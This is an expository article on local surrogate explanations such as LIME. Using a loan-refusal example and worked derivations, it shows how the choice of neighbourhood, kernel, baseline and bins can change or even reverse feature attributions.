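# How the choice of neighbourhood and perturbation distribution determines which explanation counts as faithful

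## Local explanations, surrogate models and the meaning of faithfulness

In machine learning, a local explanation explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Some models, such as a short scoring formula or a small decision tree, hardly need one because a person can read them directly. A neural network or a forest of a thousand trees is too large for that, so researchers have built methods that explain a finished model from the outside. Many of these methods change the input in various ways, record how the output changes, and summarise the results in a few numbers.

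Credit is a standard example, partly because the law requires explanations. Suppose a bank trains a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses everyone who scores above 0.5. One applicant has a modest income, heavy debts and a credit history of only two years. The model gives her 0.70, so the bank turns her down. In the United States, the bank must send her the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, quote the official interpretation of the rule, which says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A 2026 revision of the regulation kept that requirement.

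The bank's model is the black-box model, f. "Black-box" means that the explanation method uses only f's outputs on chosen inputs, even if f's internal workings are known. The same method therefore works whether f is a neural network or a forest of trees. The refused application is the explained input, x₀, and f(x₀) is 0.70.

The reasons could come from a feature attribution, which gives each input feature one number for its influence on the prediction. This applicant's attribution might be +0.20 for credit history, +0.15 for debt and −0.05 for income, where a plus sign means that the feature raised the estimated risk. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) work through a similar case in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, where a model assigns a borrower an interest rate of 8%. Their attribution gives −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history. The two add up to 8 because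 Koriche and colleagues require the numbers to reproduce the prediction, a condition that many other explanations do not meet.

One common way to get such numbers is to build a local surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, that imitates f near x₀. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, reduce surrogate methods to two steps, in which one builds an optionally weighted set of inputs around x₀ and then trains the simple model to match f's outputs on that set. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients can serve as the feature attribution.

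### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can follow. The model itself may use word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) or three colour values for every pixel, which a person cannot readily interpret, so Ribeiro and colleagues base the explanation on a row of on/off switches. Each switch stands for the presence of a word in a text, or for a patch of similar pixels in an image, which the program either keeps or greys out. For the loan, there could be a switch for each entry on the form, where 1 keeps the applicant's own value and 0 replaces it with something else.

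1. The program draws many changed inputs by flipping switches at random. (The rules for the draw differ between text, images and tables.) Each changed input has two descriptions, the full one, z, which f can process, and the row of switches, z′.
2. It runs f on every z and records the output f(z).
3. It gives every z a weight π(z), close to 1 if z resembles x₀ and close to 0 if it does not.
4. It fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs, using the switches as inputs and only a handful of them.

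Ribeiro and colleagues write the result as the solution of an optimisation problem:

ξ(x₀) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here ξ(x₀) is the explanation of the prediction at x₀, and G is the class of simple models it is chosen from. The loss L(f, g, π) measures how badly g matches f in the region that π defines as local. Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. Minimising L alone could give a g as hard to read as f, while minimising Ω alone would give a trivially simple g that has nothing to do with f.

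This formula is a template, and the published method fills it in. G becomes the class of linear models, and the loss becomes

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the changed inputs in the sample. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weights fall as the distance grows. The penalty Ω is a hard cap: zero if g uses at most K features, infinite if it uses more. An exact search over all sets of K features is too slow, so the program first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

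Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between g and f over all the points. Weighted least squares first multiplies each squared gap by the weight of its point, so a changed application with weight 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with weight 0.1. A linear model usually cannot match f everywhere, so the weights determine where it matches well.

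The method is practical for everyday use. With 5,000 changed inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest on a laptop in under three seconds, though an image network took about ten minutes. They also acknowledged two limits. First, the chosen switches cannot express some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches will reveal that it relies on the sepia tone. Second, if f curves sharply even close to x₀, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well g fits the sampled points and showing users the result.

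Switching off a feature such as income also means choosing a value to replace it, because the bank's model needs a number in that field. The replacement value is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common choices, including zero, the population mean, a draw from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Zero income compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, while the mean compares her with a typical customer, so the two baselines can give income different attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes two linear models that are equivalent except for how they encode gender. A zero baseline gives them different attributions because zero stands for something different in each, but a mean baseline removes the discrepancy over gender. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*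 (2021) reports tests of common baselines on tabular data with four attribution methods, and no baseline was best throughout, so the gender example does not make the mean the right choice in general.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a stricter standard that requires an explanation to accurately represent the model's "reasoning process", but they note that there is no settled account of what such a process is or how to compare two of them. A method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs can at most represent its behaviour accurately.

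Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation much shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think it pointless to keep proving this of one method after another. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, for which models and in which parts of the input space. With a surrogate g, one can at least directly measure its agreement with the model f, called fidelity, by running both on the same inputs.

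Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness differently. They trained product-review classifiers that were simple enough to read, using at most ten features for any one review, and checked how many of those features LIME recovered. On average, it recovered over 90%. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to such simple models, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the large models that need explaining.

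**Plausibility** is how convincing people find an explanation, and it is easily mistaken for faithfulness. A loan officer would find "short credit history, high debt" convincing whether or not f used either feature. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet every highlight would be false as a statement about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Galinkin's *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when the explanations shown with it were wrong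 or random.

Faithfulness is also separate from **accuracy about the world**. A faithful explanation of a bad model describes its bad behaviour, which is often why someone wanted the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without and then with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. An explanation that pointed to ears and muzzles would have better reflected how the animals differ, but it would have misdescribed the classifier. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) likewise points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce a model's errors, so one has to check real-world accuracy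 separately.

Sometimes people care about the world rather than the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a borrower refused a loan, who needs to know how the bank's model works, with a biologist who trains a model on gene activity in leukaemia patients to learn about the genes. The biologist has little interest in the particular model, since many others might fit the data equally well. Faithfulness to the model matters most for the borrower, who should be told if f penalises short credit histories for no good reason.

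Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), working with credit-risk data in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, call explanations **stable** when repeated LIME runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. The results often differ because each run draws new perturbed inputs. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree forest trained on breast-cancer data, with 1,000 perturbed inputs per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently.

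Such instability is a good reason to distrust any single run, but it is different from unfaithfulness. A program that answered "income" for every applicant would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. The coefficients can also shift without making the fit worse. When Burger redrew the sample from the same pool of nearby records, the top-ranked feature changed in 8% of 250 explanations, while the average squared disagreement with the model stayed at 0.0064. Drawing more perturbed inputs reduces this noise but cannot show that the program was drawing the right ones.

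### What counts as near

Ribeiro and colleagues ask that a local explanation match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". The refused applicant's vicinity presumably includes someone who earns $500 a year more than she does, but it is much less clear whether it includes someone with a ten-year credit history, or someone with her debts and three times her income. If f hardly changes with small differences in credit history but drops steeply once it passes five years, a surrogate fitted only to small differences will give credit history almost no weight, while one fitted to larger differences may rank it first. Both would describe f correctly over the inputs they were fitted to.

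In the LIME formula, π and the rule for drawing z determine the neighbourhood. The formula works with any π and gives no basis for choosing one. In Koriche and colleagues' method, the user supplies the corresponding number to specify how local the explanation should be. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six surrogate methods and found general agreement that a surrogate should reflect the model's behaviour in the locality of the input, but no consensus on what that means. In their view, the choice of neighbourhood controls the meaning of the explanation. This seems right, because the same +0.20 for credit history is about small changes under one choice and large ones under another.

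Numerical scores do not remove the problem. Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified" and prove that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first measure, infidelity, compares the output changes that an attribution predicts with the actual changes in f's output. The second measures what happens to the output when only the selected features are kept, and the third measures what happens when they are deleted.

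"Near the input" has no meaning until someone specifies which changed inputs count and how much weight each one gets. This choice is a parameter of the explanation, just as the kernel width is a parameter of the program, but attributions usually appear without it, as a bar chart or a short list of reasons. Sarpong and Commey trace many known failures of attribution methods to implicit choices like this, which users rarely see, and they want authors to report them. The applicant's letter may name her credit history and her debts, but neither she nor a regulator can check whether those reasons are faithful without knowing which changed applications were used and how each was weighted.

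## How the neighbourhood enters the definition, with two worked examples

LIME determines which changed inputs count by drawing them from a perturbation distribution, P, and weighting each one with a locality kernel, π. The best-fitting surrogate depends only on P and π combined.

### Sampling and weighting are one choice

Suppose the bank's changed applications fall into two groups, near and far. The program draws a near one 20% of the time and a far one 80% of the time, and the kernel gives near ones a weight of 0.9 and far ones a weight of 0.1. In a large sample, near applications add 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the average weight and far ones add 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so near ones account for 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of the total weight in the fit. The surrogate would be the same if the program drew near applications 69% of the time and used no weights, or if it drew both groups equally often and gave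 them weights of 0.9 and 0.4.

The same arithmetic works for any P and π. Let Z be the average weight of a draw from P, and define

Q(z) = π(z) · P(z) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q is the neighbourhood distribution, and substituting it into the weighted loss gives

Σ P(z) · π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² = Z · Σ Q(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sums run over all possible changed inputs (for continuous inputs, integrals replace them). Z does not depend on g. The g that minimises the weighted error under P is therefore also the g that minimises the plain, unweighted error under Q. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove this for any loss, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, use the same step to rewrite LIME's kernel as a sampling distribution.

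If the weighted problem includes a penalty λR(g) on the surrogate's coefficients, dividing everything by Z changes that penalty to (λ/Z)R(g). This doesn't affect a hard cap on the number of features, because its penalty is always either zero or infinite. But the LIME software uses ridge regression by default, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. No weight exceeds 1, so Z is at most 1, and it shrinks as the kernel narrows. Narrowing the kernel therefore also strengthens the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

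The equality holds for averages over the whole distribution, which a finite sample only approximates. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the sample grows, and that these values depend on the model, the explained input and the settings. Weighted draws from P and direct draws from Q lead to the same values, but at different rates. If nearly all draws from P have negligible weight, the fit depends on only a few of them, and Tan and colleagues show that sampling directly from Q then needs far fewer draws.

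### The binomial form of LIME

For on/off features, Q can take a very simple form. LIME for images, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, keeps or removes each patch by the toss of a fair coin, so every row of switches is equally likely. Suppose the kernel uses the ordinary straight-line distance between a row of switches and the row in which everything is on. The squared distance is then just the number of removed features, r, and the weight is

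π = exp(−r/σ²)

This is a product with one factor of exp(−1/σ²) for each removed feature. A kept feature contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying independent coin tosses by such a product leaves the tosses independent and only changes the odds, from 1 : 1 to 1 : exp(−1/σ²). Under Q, then, the program keeps each feature independently with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

Tan and colleagues call this the binomial form because the number of kept features follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The table shows this form for an input with 20 features.

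| Kernel width σ | Chance of keeping a feature, p | Average number removed, out of 20 | Penalty multiplier, 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.4 | about 730,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.4 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.8 | about 10 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 9.8 | about 1.5 |

Even at σ = 1, the typical changed input lacks more than a quarter of its features. The explained input has the largest weight, but it makes up only 0.2% of the neighbourhood because it is one of about a million rows of switches. p never falls below ½ however wide the kernel is, so no σ produces a neighbourhood in which most features are usually missing.

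The formula for p depends on both the coin tosses and the straight-line distance. The image software instead defaults to cosine distance, which measures the angle between two rows of switches. A kernel width can't be interpreted without knowing which distance is used. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, removing one patch gives a weight of about 0.995 under the software's cosine formula and about 0.0000001 under the straight-line formula.

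The same kernel can also give quite different neighbourhoods when the sampling rule changes. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes a text version with the same cosine kernel but a different sampling rule. The program first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. For a text with 20 distinct words, it removes exactly one word in 5% of draws, while tossing a coin for each word would do so in about 0.002%.

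### Example 1: a curved function

An invented model with one numerical input, f(x) = x³ − x, shows how much can depend on Q. The input to be explained is x₀ = 0. The function falls between x = −0.577 and x = 0.577 and rises everywhere else. The surrogate is a straight line, g(x) = a + bx, and its slope b is the attribution.

Draw x from a distribution that is symmetric around 0 and has standard deviation σ, and write E for the average over those draws. The best line minimises E[(x³ − x − a − bx)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

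E[x⁴] − E[x²] − a·E[x] − b·E[x²] = 0

By symmetry E[x] = 0, and E[x²] = σ², so

b = E[x⁴]/σ² − 1

The slope thus depends on the fourth moment, E[x⁴], which is sensitive to how often large values occur. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise it is 3σ⁴, and for uniform noise, where all values within a fixed range are equally likely, it is 9σ⁴/5. Hence

Gaussian: b = 3σ² − 1

uniform: b = 9σ²/5 − 1

| Standard deviation σ | Slope, Gaussian noise | Slope, uniform noise |
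|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| 0.65 | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.80 |

With Gaussian noise, the attribution changes sign near σ = 0.577. Someone who used σ = 0.1 would report that raising x lowers the output, while σ = 1 would lead them to report the opposite. Neither report would be a mistake, and the difference isn't due to sampling noise, because these are exact averages. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar sign change in a real LIME explanation, where the coefficient of the word "came" went from negative to positive as the kernel widened.

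The row for σ = 0.65 shows that width is not enough to specify a neighbourhood. The uniform and Gaussian distributions have the same centre and standard deviation but give slopes of opposite sign. The uniform draws all lie within 1.13 of zero. About 8% of the Gaussian draws lie further out, where the cubic term is large, and they account for 70% of the Gaussian's fourth moment.

The kernel width alone is even less informative. If P is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the kernel is exp(−x²/w²), then Q is also Gaussian, with 1/σ² = 1/s² + 2/w². With w = 1, the slope is −0.5 for s = 0.5, exactly 0 for s = 1, and +0.33 for s = 2. A paper that reported only "kernel width 1" would be compatible with all three slopes.

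A better fit gives little reason to prefer the smaller neighbourhood, because almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range. Under Gaussian noise, the fitted line accounts for 99.9% of the variance in f at σ = 0.1 but only 40% at σ = 1, which is a good reason to distrust the second line as a detailed description of f. Buja and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations I* that, in regression generally, a linear model has a better chance of looking correct when the inputs cover a narrow range. If the user wants to know what happens when x rises from 0 to 2, the line fitted at σ = 0.1 predicts a fall of 1.94, but the output rises by 6.

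### Example 2: an interaction between features

The second example uses on/off features and the binomial form. Suppose the bank's model produces a raw risk score rather than a probability, and that for this applicant

f = z₁·z₂ + 0.7·z₃

The switches stand for her short credit history (z₁), her heavy debts (z₂) and her modest income (z₃). Switching one off replaces her value with a harmless one. The score rises by 1 when z₁ and z₂ are both on and by 0.7 when z₃ is on, so it is 1.7 when all three are on.

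We fit a linear surrogate with an intercept and no penalty, keeping each feature independently with probability p. Because of this independence, a feature's least-squares coefficient is the average of f when the feature is kept minus the average of f when it is dropped.

- For credit history, the average is p + 0.7p when the switch is on and 0.7p when it is off. The coefficient is p.
- Debt plays the same part in f, so its coefficient is also p.
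- For income, the averages are p² + 0.7 and p². The coefficient is 0.7.

The intercept has to make the averages of f and g agree, which gives −p². The surrogate is

g = −p² + p·z₁ + p·z₂ + 0.7·z₃

| Kernel width σ | Credit history | Debt | Income | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 | income |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | credit history and debt |

The order flips at σ ≈ 1.09, where p = 0.7. If the bank's letter had room for only one reason, that reason would be her income under a wide kernel, and her credit history or her debts under a narrower one. The model, the applicant, the features and the baseline are the same in both cases.

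Removing the applicant's credit history lowers her score by 1 if her debts are still on the form, and by nothing if they are already gone. The debts are present in a fraction p of the neighbourhood, so the average effect is p. They are present in her real application, and a narrower kernel comes closer to that situation. However, as σ shrinks, both coefficients approach 1, which suggests that removing both history and debt would lower the score by 2, when it would actually lower it by 1. The narrowest possible kernel is therefore not necessarily the best. The surrogate also does not exactly reproduce the applicant's own score of 1.7, giving 1.51 at σ = 2 and 1.63 at σ = 1.

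*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives the general rule in game theory, where the features are players who may or may not join a coalition. When players join independently, each product term in f adds to the coefficient of every player in it in the linear approximation. The amount added is the term's own coefficient times the joining probabilities of the other players in the term. For a product of m features, each kept with probability p, every feature gets a coefficient of pᵐ⁻¹.

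Larger interactions are therefore more sensitive to the kernel. In a product of five features, each has a coefficient of 0.93 at σ = 0.5, 0.29 at σ = 1 and 0.10 at σ = 2. Garreau and Mardaoui checked a closely related case on an image of a handwritten digit. Their model output 1 only if every pixel of a chosen shape was bright. When the shape was spread over m patches, LIME gave each patch a coefficient of about 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is the same formula with p = ½. So even if the model would have output 0 without a patch, that patch can get a small coefficient merely because many other patches were needed too.

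### When the choice makes no difference

If f is linear in the surrogate's features, a linear surrogate can match it exactly. The error is then zero on every changed input, whatever its weight, so every neighbourhood gives the same coefficients, subject to two conditions.

- Every feature must vary, and no feature may be determined by the others. If the program always removed debt and income together, the outputs would reveal only the sum of their two coefficients. Buja and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, exclude such input distributions for this reason.
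- The fit must have no penalty that stops it from matching f. Ridge regression shrinks even correct coefficients, by an amount that depends on Q, and a cap of five features rules out an exact match to a linear model that uses ten.

The choice does matter for nonlinear functions. Buja and colleagues prove in their 2014 paper that least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear. As in the loan example, a feature's effect in a nonlinear function varies with its own value (curvature) or with the values of other features (interaction). A single coefficient can only be some average of these effects, and the neighbourhood determines the weights.

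Han and colleagues show that, with Gaussian noise, the least-squares slope exactly equals the average derivative of f over the neighbourhood. The derivative of x³ − x is 3x² − 1, and its average is 3σ² − 1, the same slope as before.

Two different neighbourhoods can still give the same explanation under the theorem. For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1, every neighbourhood that is symmetric around 1 gives a slope of 2, whatever its width. If x is instead drawn uniformly from 1 to 2, so that the neighbourhood lies only on one side of x₀, the slope is 3. A slope that stays the same when the kernel width changes is therefore weak evidence that f is linear near x₀.

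On/off features remove curvature as a source of dependence on the neighbourhood, leaving only interactions between features. Each feature takes only two values, and a straight line can always pass through two points. If f is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, then f is exactly linear in the on/off features and the neighbourhood has no effect on the coefficients.

The baseline still matters. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the risk score by 0.01 and the applicant earns $30,000. Her income gets a coefficient of −0.30 with a baseline of zero and +0.30 with a baseline of $60,000. Because the model is linear, neither coefficient depends on the kernel, but changing the baseline reverses the sign.

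### What has to be fixed

A "best" local explanation is well defined only after someone has made all of the following choices.

1. **The features of the surrogate.** For the cubic, a line in x has a slope that depends on σ. A switch between x = 2 and a baseline of x = 0 always gets a coefficient of 6.
2. **The baseline**, if the features are switches. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch may get a coefficient near zero, even if it is important to the prediction, simply because its replacement looks much like the original.
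3. **The perturbation distribution**, including its centre and shape as well as its spread.
4. **The locality kernel**, which means its formula, its distance and its width. Choices 3 and 4 affect the ideal fit only through their normalised product, Q, so reporting Q is enough, apart from the factor Z in any penalty.
5. **The loss.** Some methods match the derivatives of f rather than its outputs. Under uniform noise with σ = 0.65, the line whose slope best matches the derivatives of the cubic has a slope of +0.27, while the line that best matches its outputs has a slope of −0.24.
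6. **The class of surrogates**, including any intercept, penalty or limit on the number of features. Dropping the intercept from the loan example at σ = 1 changes the coefficients from 0.73, 0.73 and 0.70 to 0.51, 0.51 and 0.48.

Han and colleagues use a shorter list for their general framework, which covers eight explanation methods. Their list contains the class of surrogates, the neighbourhood distribution, the loss, and the operation that combines the input with the noise. That operation might add noise to a number or multiply a feature by 0 or 1, so it covers part of what the baseline does in this report's list. Neither list includes the number of draws or the random seed, because they do not affect which explanation is best.

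In practice, most of these choices are software defaults. A user of LIME's image explainer can supply just a picture and a model, and the program sets the patches, a kernel width of 0.25, cosine distance, ridge regression and a baseline colour. The documentation entry for the colour setting contains only the word "TODO".

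## How LIME's sampling rule and kernel width change its explanations

The examples so far either drew numbers around x₀ or switched features on and off. Tabular LIME, the version of LIME for tables, falls between these two approaches. It divides each numerical feature into ranges, called bins, and compares the applicant's bin with the others. The bins affect the explanation as much as the kernel does. LIME's output also varies with the random seed, but most of the effects described here would remain with unlimited samples.

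### Tabular LIME step by step

Suppose the refused applicant earns $30,000. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what LIME's software does by default when every feature is numerical.

1. **Bins.** The program splits each feature at the quartiles of a data set, usually the training data. If the quartiles of income are $25,000, $40,000 and $65,000, the applicant falls into the second of four bins.
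2. **Sampling a bin.** For each changed application, it picks one bin per feature. All four bins are equally likely, and the picks for different features are independent.
3. **Drawing a value.** Within the chosen bin, it draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The curve's mean and spread come from the training data in that bin.
4. **Recoding.** It records a 1 for each feature that landed in the applicant's own bin and a 0 for each one that did not. The model f receives the actual numbers, but the surrogate receives only the ones and zeros.
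5. **Weighting.** If r features landed in a different bin from the applicant's, the weight is exp(−r/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. (The earlier formula had σ² in place of 2ν².)
6. **Regression.** It fits a linear model to f's outputs by weighted ridge regression, using 5,000 changed applications by default.

The income coefficient therefore compares incomes between $25,000 and $40,000 with all other incomes. The other three bins together serve as the baseline, as in the comparison for on/off features.

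The explained input affects this procedure only through its bins. Applicants who earn $26,000 and $39,000 get the same explanation if their other features also share bins. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a model of wine data, where explanations of two wines from the same bins differed only by sampling noise. But applicants who earn $39,900 and $40,100 may get very different explanations. The kernel also ignores differences within a bin, so changing the refused applicant's income to $40,100 counts as the same distance as changing it to $200,000.

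### The default kernel width

Published accounts disagree on LIME's default kernel width and also assume different kernels. Four papers each give a different value: Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper* and their earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020); Lin, Covert and Lee's *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023); and *s-LIME* by Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), a different method from Zhou and colleagues' *S-LIME*. LIME's own documentation gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

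| Account | Stated default for d features | Value for d = 10 | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME documentation | 0.75√d | 2.37 | exp(−r/(2ν²)), with r the number of features in a different bin |
| Garreau and von Luxburg, *Looking Deeper* | √(0.75d) | 2.74 | the same |
| Garreau and von Luxburg, *Explaining the Explainer* | 0.75d | 7.5 | exp(−D²/(2ν²)), with D the ordinary distance between the actual values |
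| Lin and colleagues | √(0.75√d) | 1.54 | exp(−D²/σ²), with D the cosine distance between rows of switches |
| Gaudel and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | exp(−D²/σ²), with D a distance between numerical values, because they turned binning off |

The documented default kernel is very wide. It sets 2ν² to 1.125d, so a changed application that differs from the applicant's in every bin has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many features there are. Without weights, a given feature lands in her bin 25% of the time. With ten features, the default kernel raises that to 27%, so the typical application in the neighbourhood still differs from hers in about seven of the ten bins.

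*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a test model whose output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. Suppose the model has six features, all spread symmetrically around zero, and x₆ is negative in the input being explained. At the default width, 48% of the neighbourhood still lies where x₆ is positive. LIME will therefore give x₄ nearly half the coefficient it would have if the second formula applied everywhere, even though small changes to x₄ don't affect this prediction. That coefficient is accurate for the neighbourhood LIME used, but few users would call that neighbourhood local. Amoukou and Brunel count such a result as a failure of local explanation.

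### A linear model under an ordinary distance kernel

Tabular LIME's surrogate uses bins instead of the model's own features, so it cannot match even a linear f exactly, and the choice of neighbourhood can affect the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* derives the explanations that Tabular LIME produces.

Garreau and von Luxburg take f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d + b, so a_j is the partial derivative of f with respect to feature j. They assume that feature j has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation s, and they weight each changed input by its ordinary distance from x₀. Multiplying the Gaussian by the kernel gives another Gaussian, with mean m_j and standard deviation t:

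m_j = (ν²μ_j + s²x₀ⱼ) / (ν² + s²)

t² = ν²s² / (ν² + s²)

This is the neighbourhood distribution. A wide kernel leaves its centre near the population mean, and a narrow one pulls it towards the explained input. With unlimited samples and no penalty, LIME's coefficient for feature j is

β_j = −a_j · θ_j / (α_j(1 − α_j))

- α_j is the share of the neighbourhood that falls into the same bin as x₀.
- θ_j depends on the edges of that bin, q₋ and q₊. It equals t/√(2π) times the difference exp(−(q₊ − m_j)²/(2t²)) − exp(−(q₋ − m_j)²/(2t²)). It is zero when the two edges are equally far from m_j, positive when the upper edge is nearer, and negative when the lower edge is nearer.

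The factor next to a_j has a simpler meaning. For a Gaussian, −θ_j/(α_j(1 − α_j)) is exactly the average value of the feature inside the bin minus its average value outside. So

β_j = a_j × (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it)

This is the same rule as for on/off features.

A feature that f doesn't use has a_j = 0 and gets a coefficient of zero, as it should, and doubling a_j doubles the coefficient. But the factor multiplying a_j differs from feature to feature, so coefficients of different features are hard to compare. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of them unused. The two active features have equally large derivatives, but at ν = 1 the first got a coefficient of 11.4 and the second −4.1. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient vanished while the first feature's stayed well away from zero.

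A coefficient vanishes when the neighbourhood is centred on the midpoint of the bin, because the averages inside and outside are then equal. Setting m_j to the midpoint and solving for the width gives

ν² = s² · (2x₀ⱼ − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μ_j)

A solution exists whenever the bin's midpoint lies between the population mean and the explained value.

Suppose income is measured in standard deviations from the mean and f rises by 1 for each one. An applicant at 0.5 falls into the third quartile bin, which runs from 0 to 0.674. The midpoint is 0.337, so the coefficient is zero at ν = 0.69. The table compares the formula with what the software's own kernel would give for the same bins and Gaussian data.

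| Kernel width ν | Coefficient, ordinary distance | Coefficient, default kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | +0.43 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 | +0.43 |
| 0.69 | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| 1 | +0.13 | +0.43 |
| very large | +0.43 | +0.43 |

At ν = 0.4, someone reading the explanation would probably conclude that income lowers the model's output, although it always raises it. The coefficient is negative because the neighbourhood is centred at 0.43, closer to the upper edge of the bin. Most of the incomes outside the bin are therefore just above it, so the average output is higher outside the bin than inside. At the narrowest widths, the sign depends only on which edge of the bin is nearer to the applicant.

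### The same model under the default kernel

The right-hand column doesn't change because the default kernel ignores how far away another bin is. Each of the other three bins gets the same weight, whatever the width, so the average outside the applicant's bin stays the same. In *Looking Deeper*, Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for the default kernel with any number of bins, p:

β_j = a_j × (M_own − average of M over the other p − 1 bins)

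M is the average value that the program draws in a bin, and M_own is that average for the bin containing x₀. The width ν does not appear in the formula. The vanishing feature in *Explaining the Explainer* is therefore a result about ordinary distance, and people who use the default settings with a linear model will not see it when they change the width. The same algebra applies to any f that is a sum of functions of one feature each.

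Changing the bins can have the same effect, though. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features, with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10, at an input where every feature was near the middle of its range. LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

The formula shows why. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. If x₀ⱼ is slightly above zero, it lies in the third bin, and the factor is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. x₀ⱼ now lies in the middle bin, whose average of 0 equals the average of the other four, so the factor is 0 and the coefficient is zero however large a_j is.

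With four bins, an input slightly below zero falls into the second bin and gets a factor of −3.33, so two nearly identical inputs on either side of zero get coefficients of opposite sign from the same linear model.

Garreau and von Luxburg regard the cancellation as undesirable because a change of bins should not erase a meaningful feature. The zero is still correct, since the coefficient measures whether middling values give a higher output on average than all other values, and in a linear model they don't. It is a mistake to read the coefficient as the effect of raising the feature. If a model depends heavily on income, its explanation for someone with a typical income could still leave income out.

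### Where the width still matters

Under the default kernel, the width can matter only if features interact, just as with on/off features. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a nonlinear model trained on wine data and plotted the coefficients of four features, one of which changed sign. The default width lay where the curves had flattened out, and they note that giving every sample a weight of 1 would produce much the same result there.

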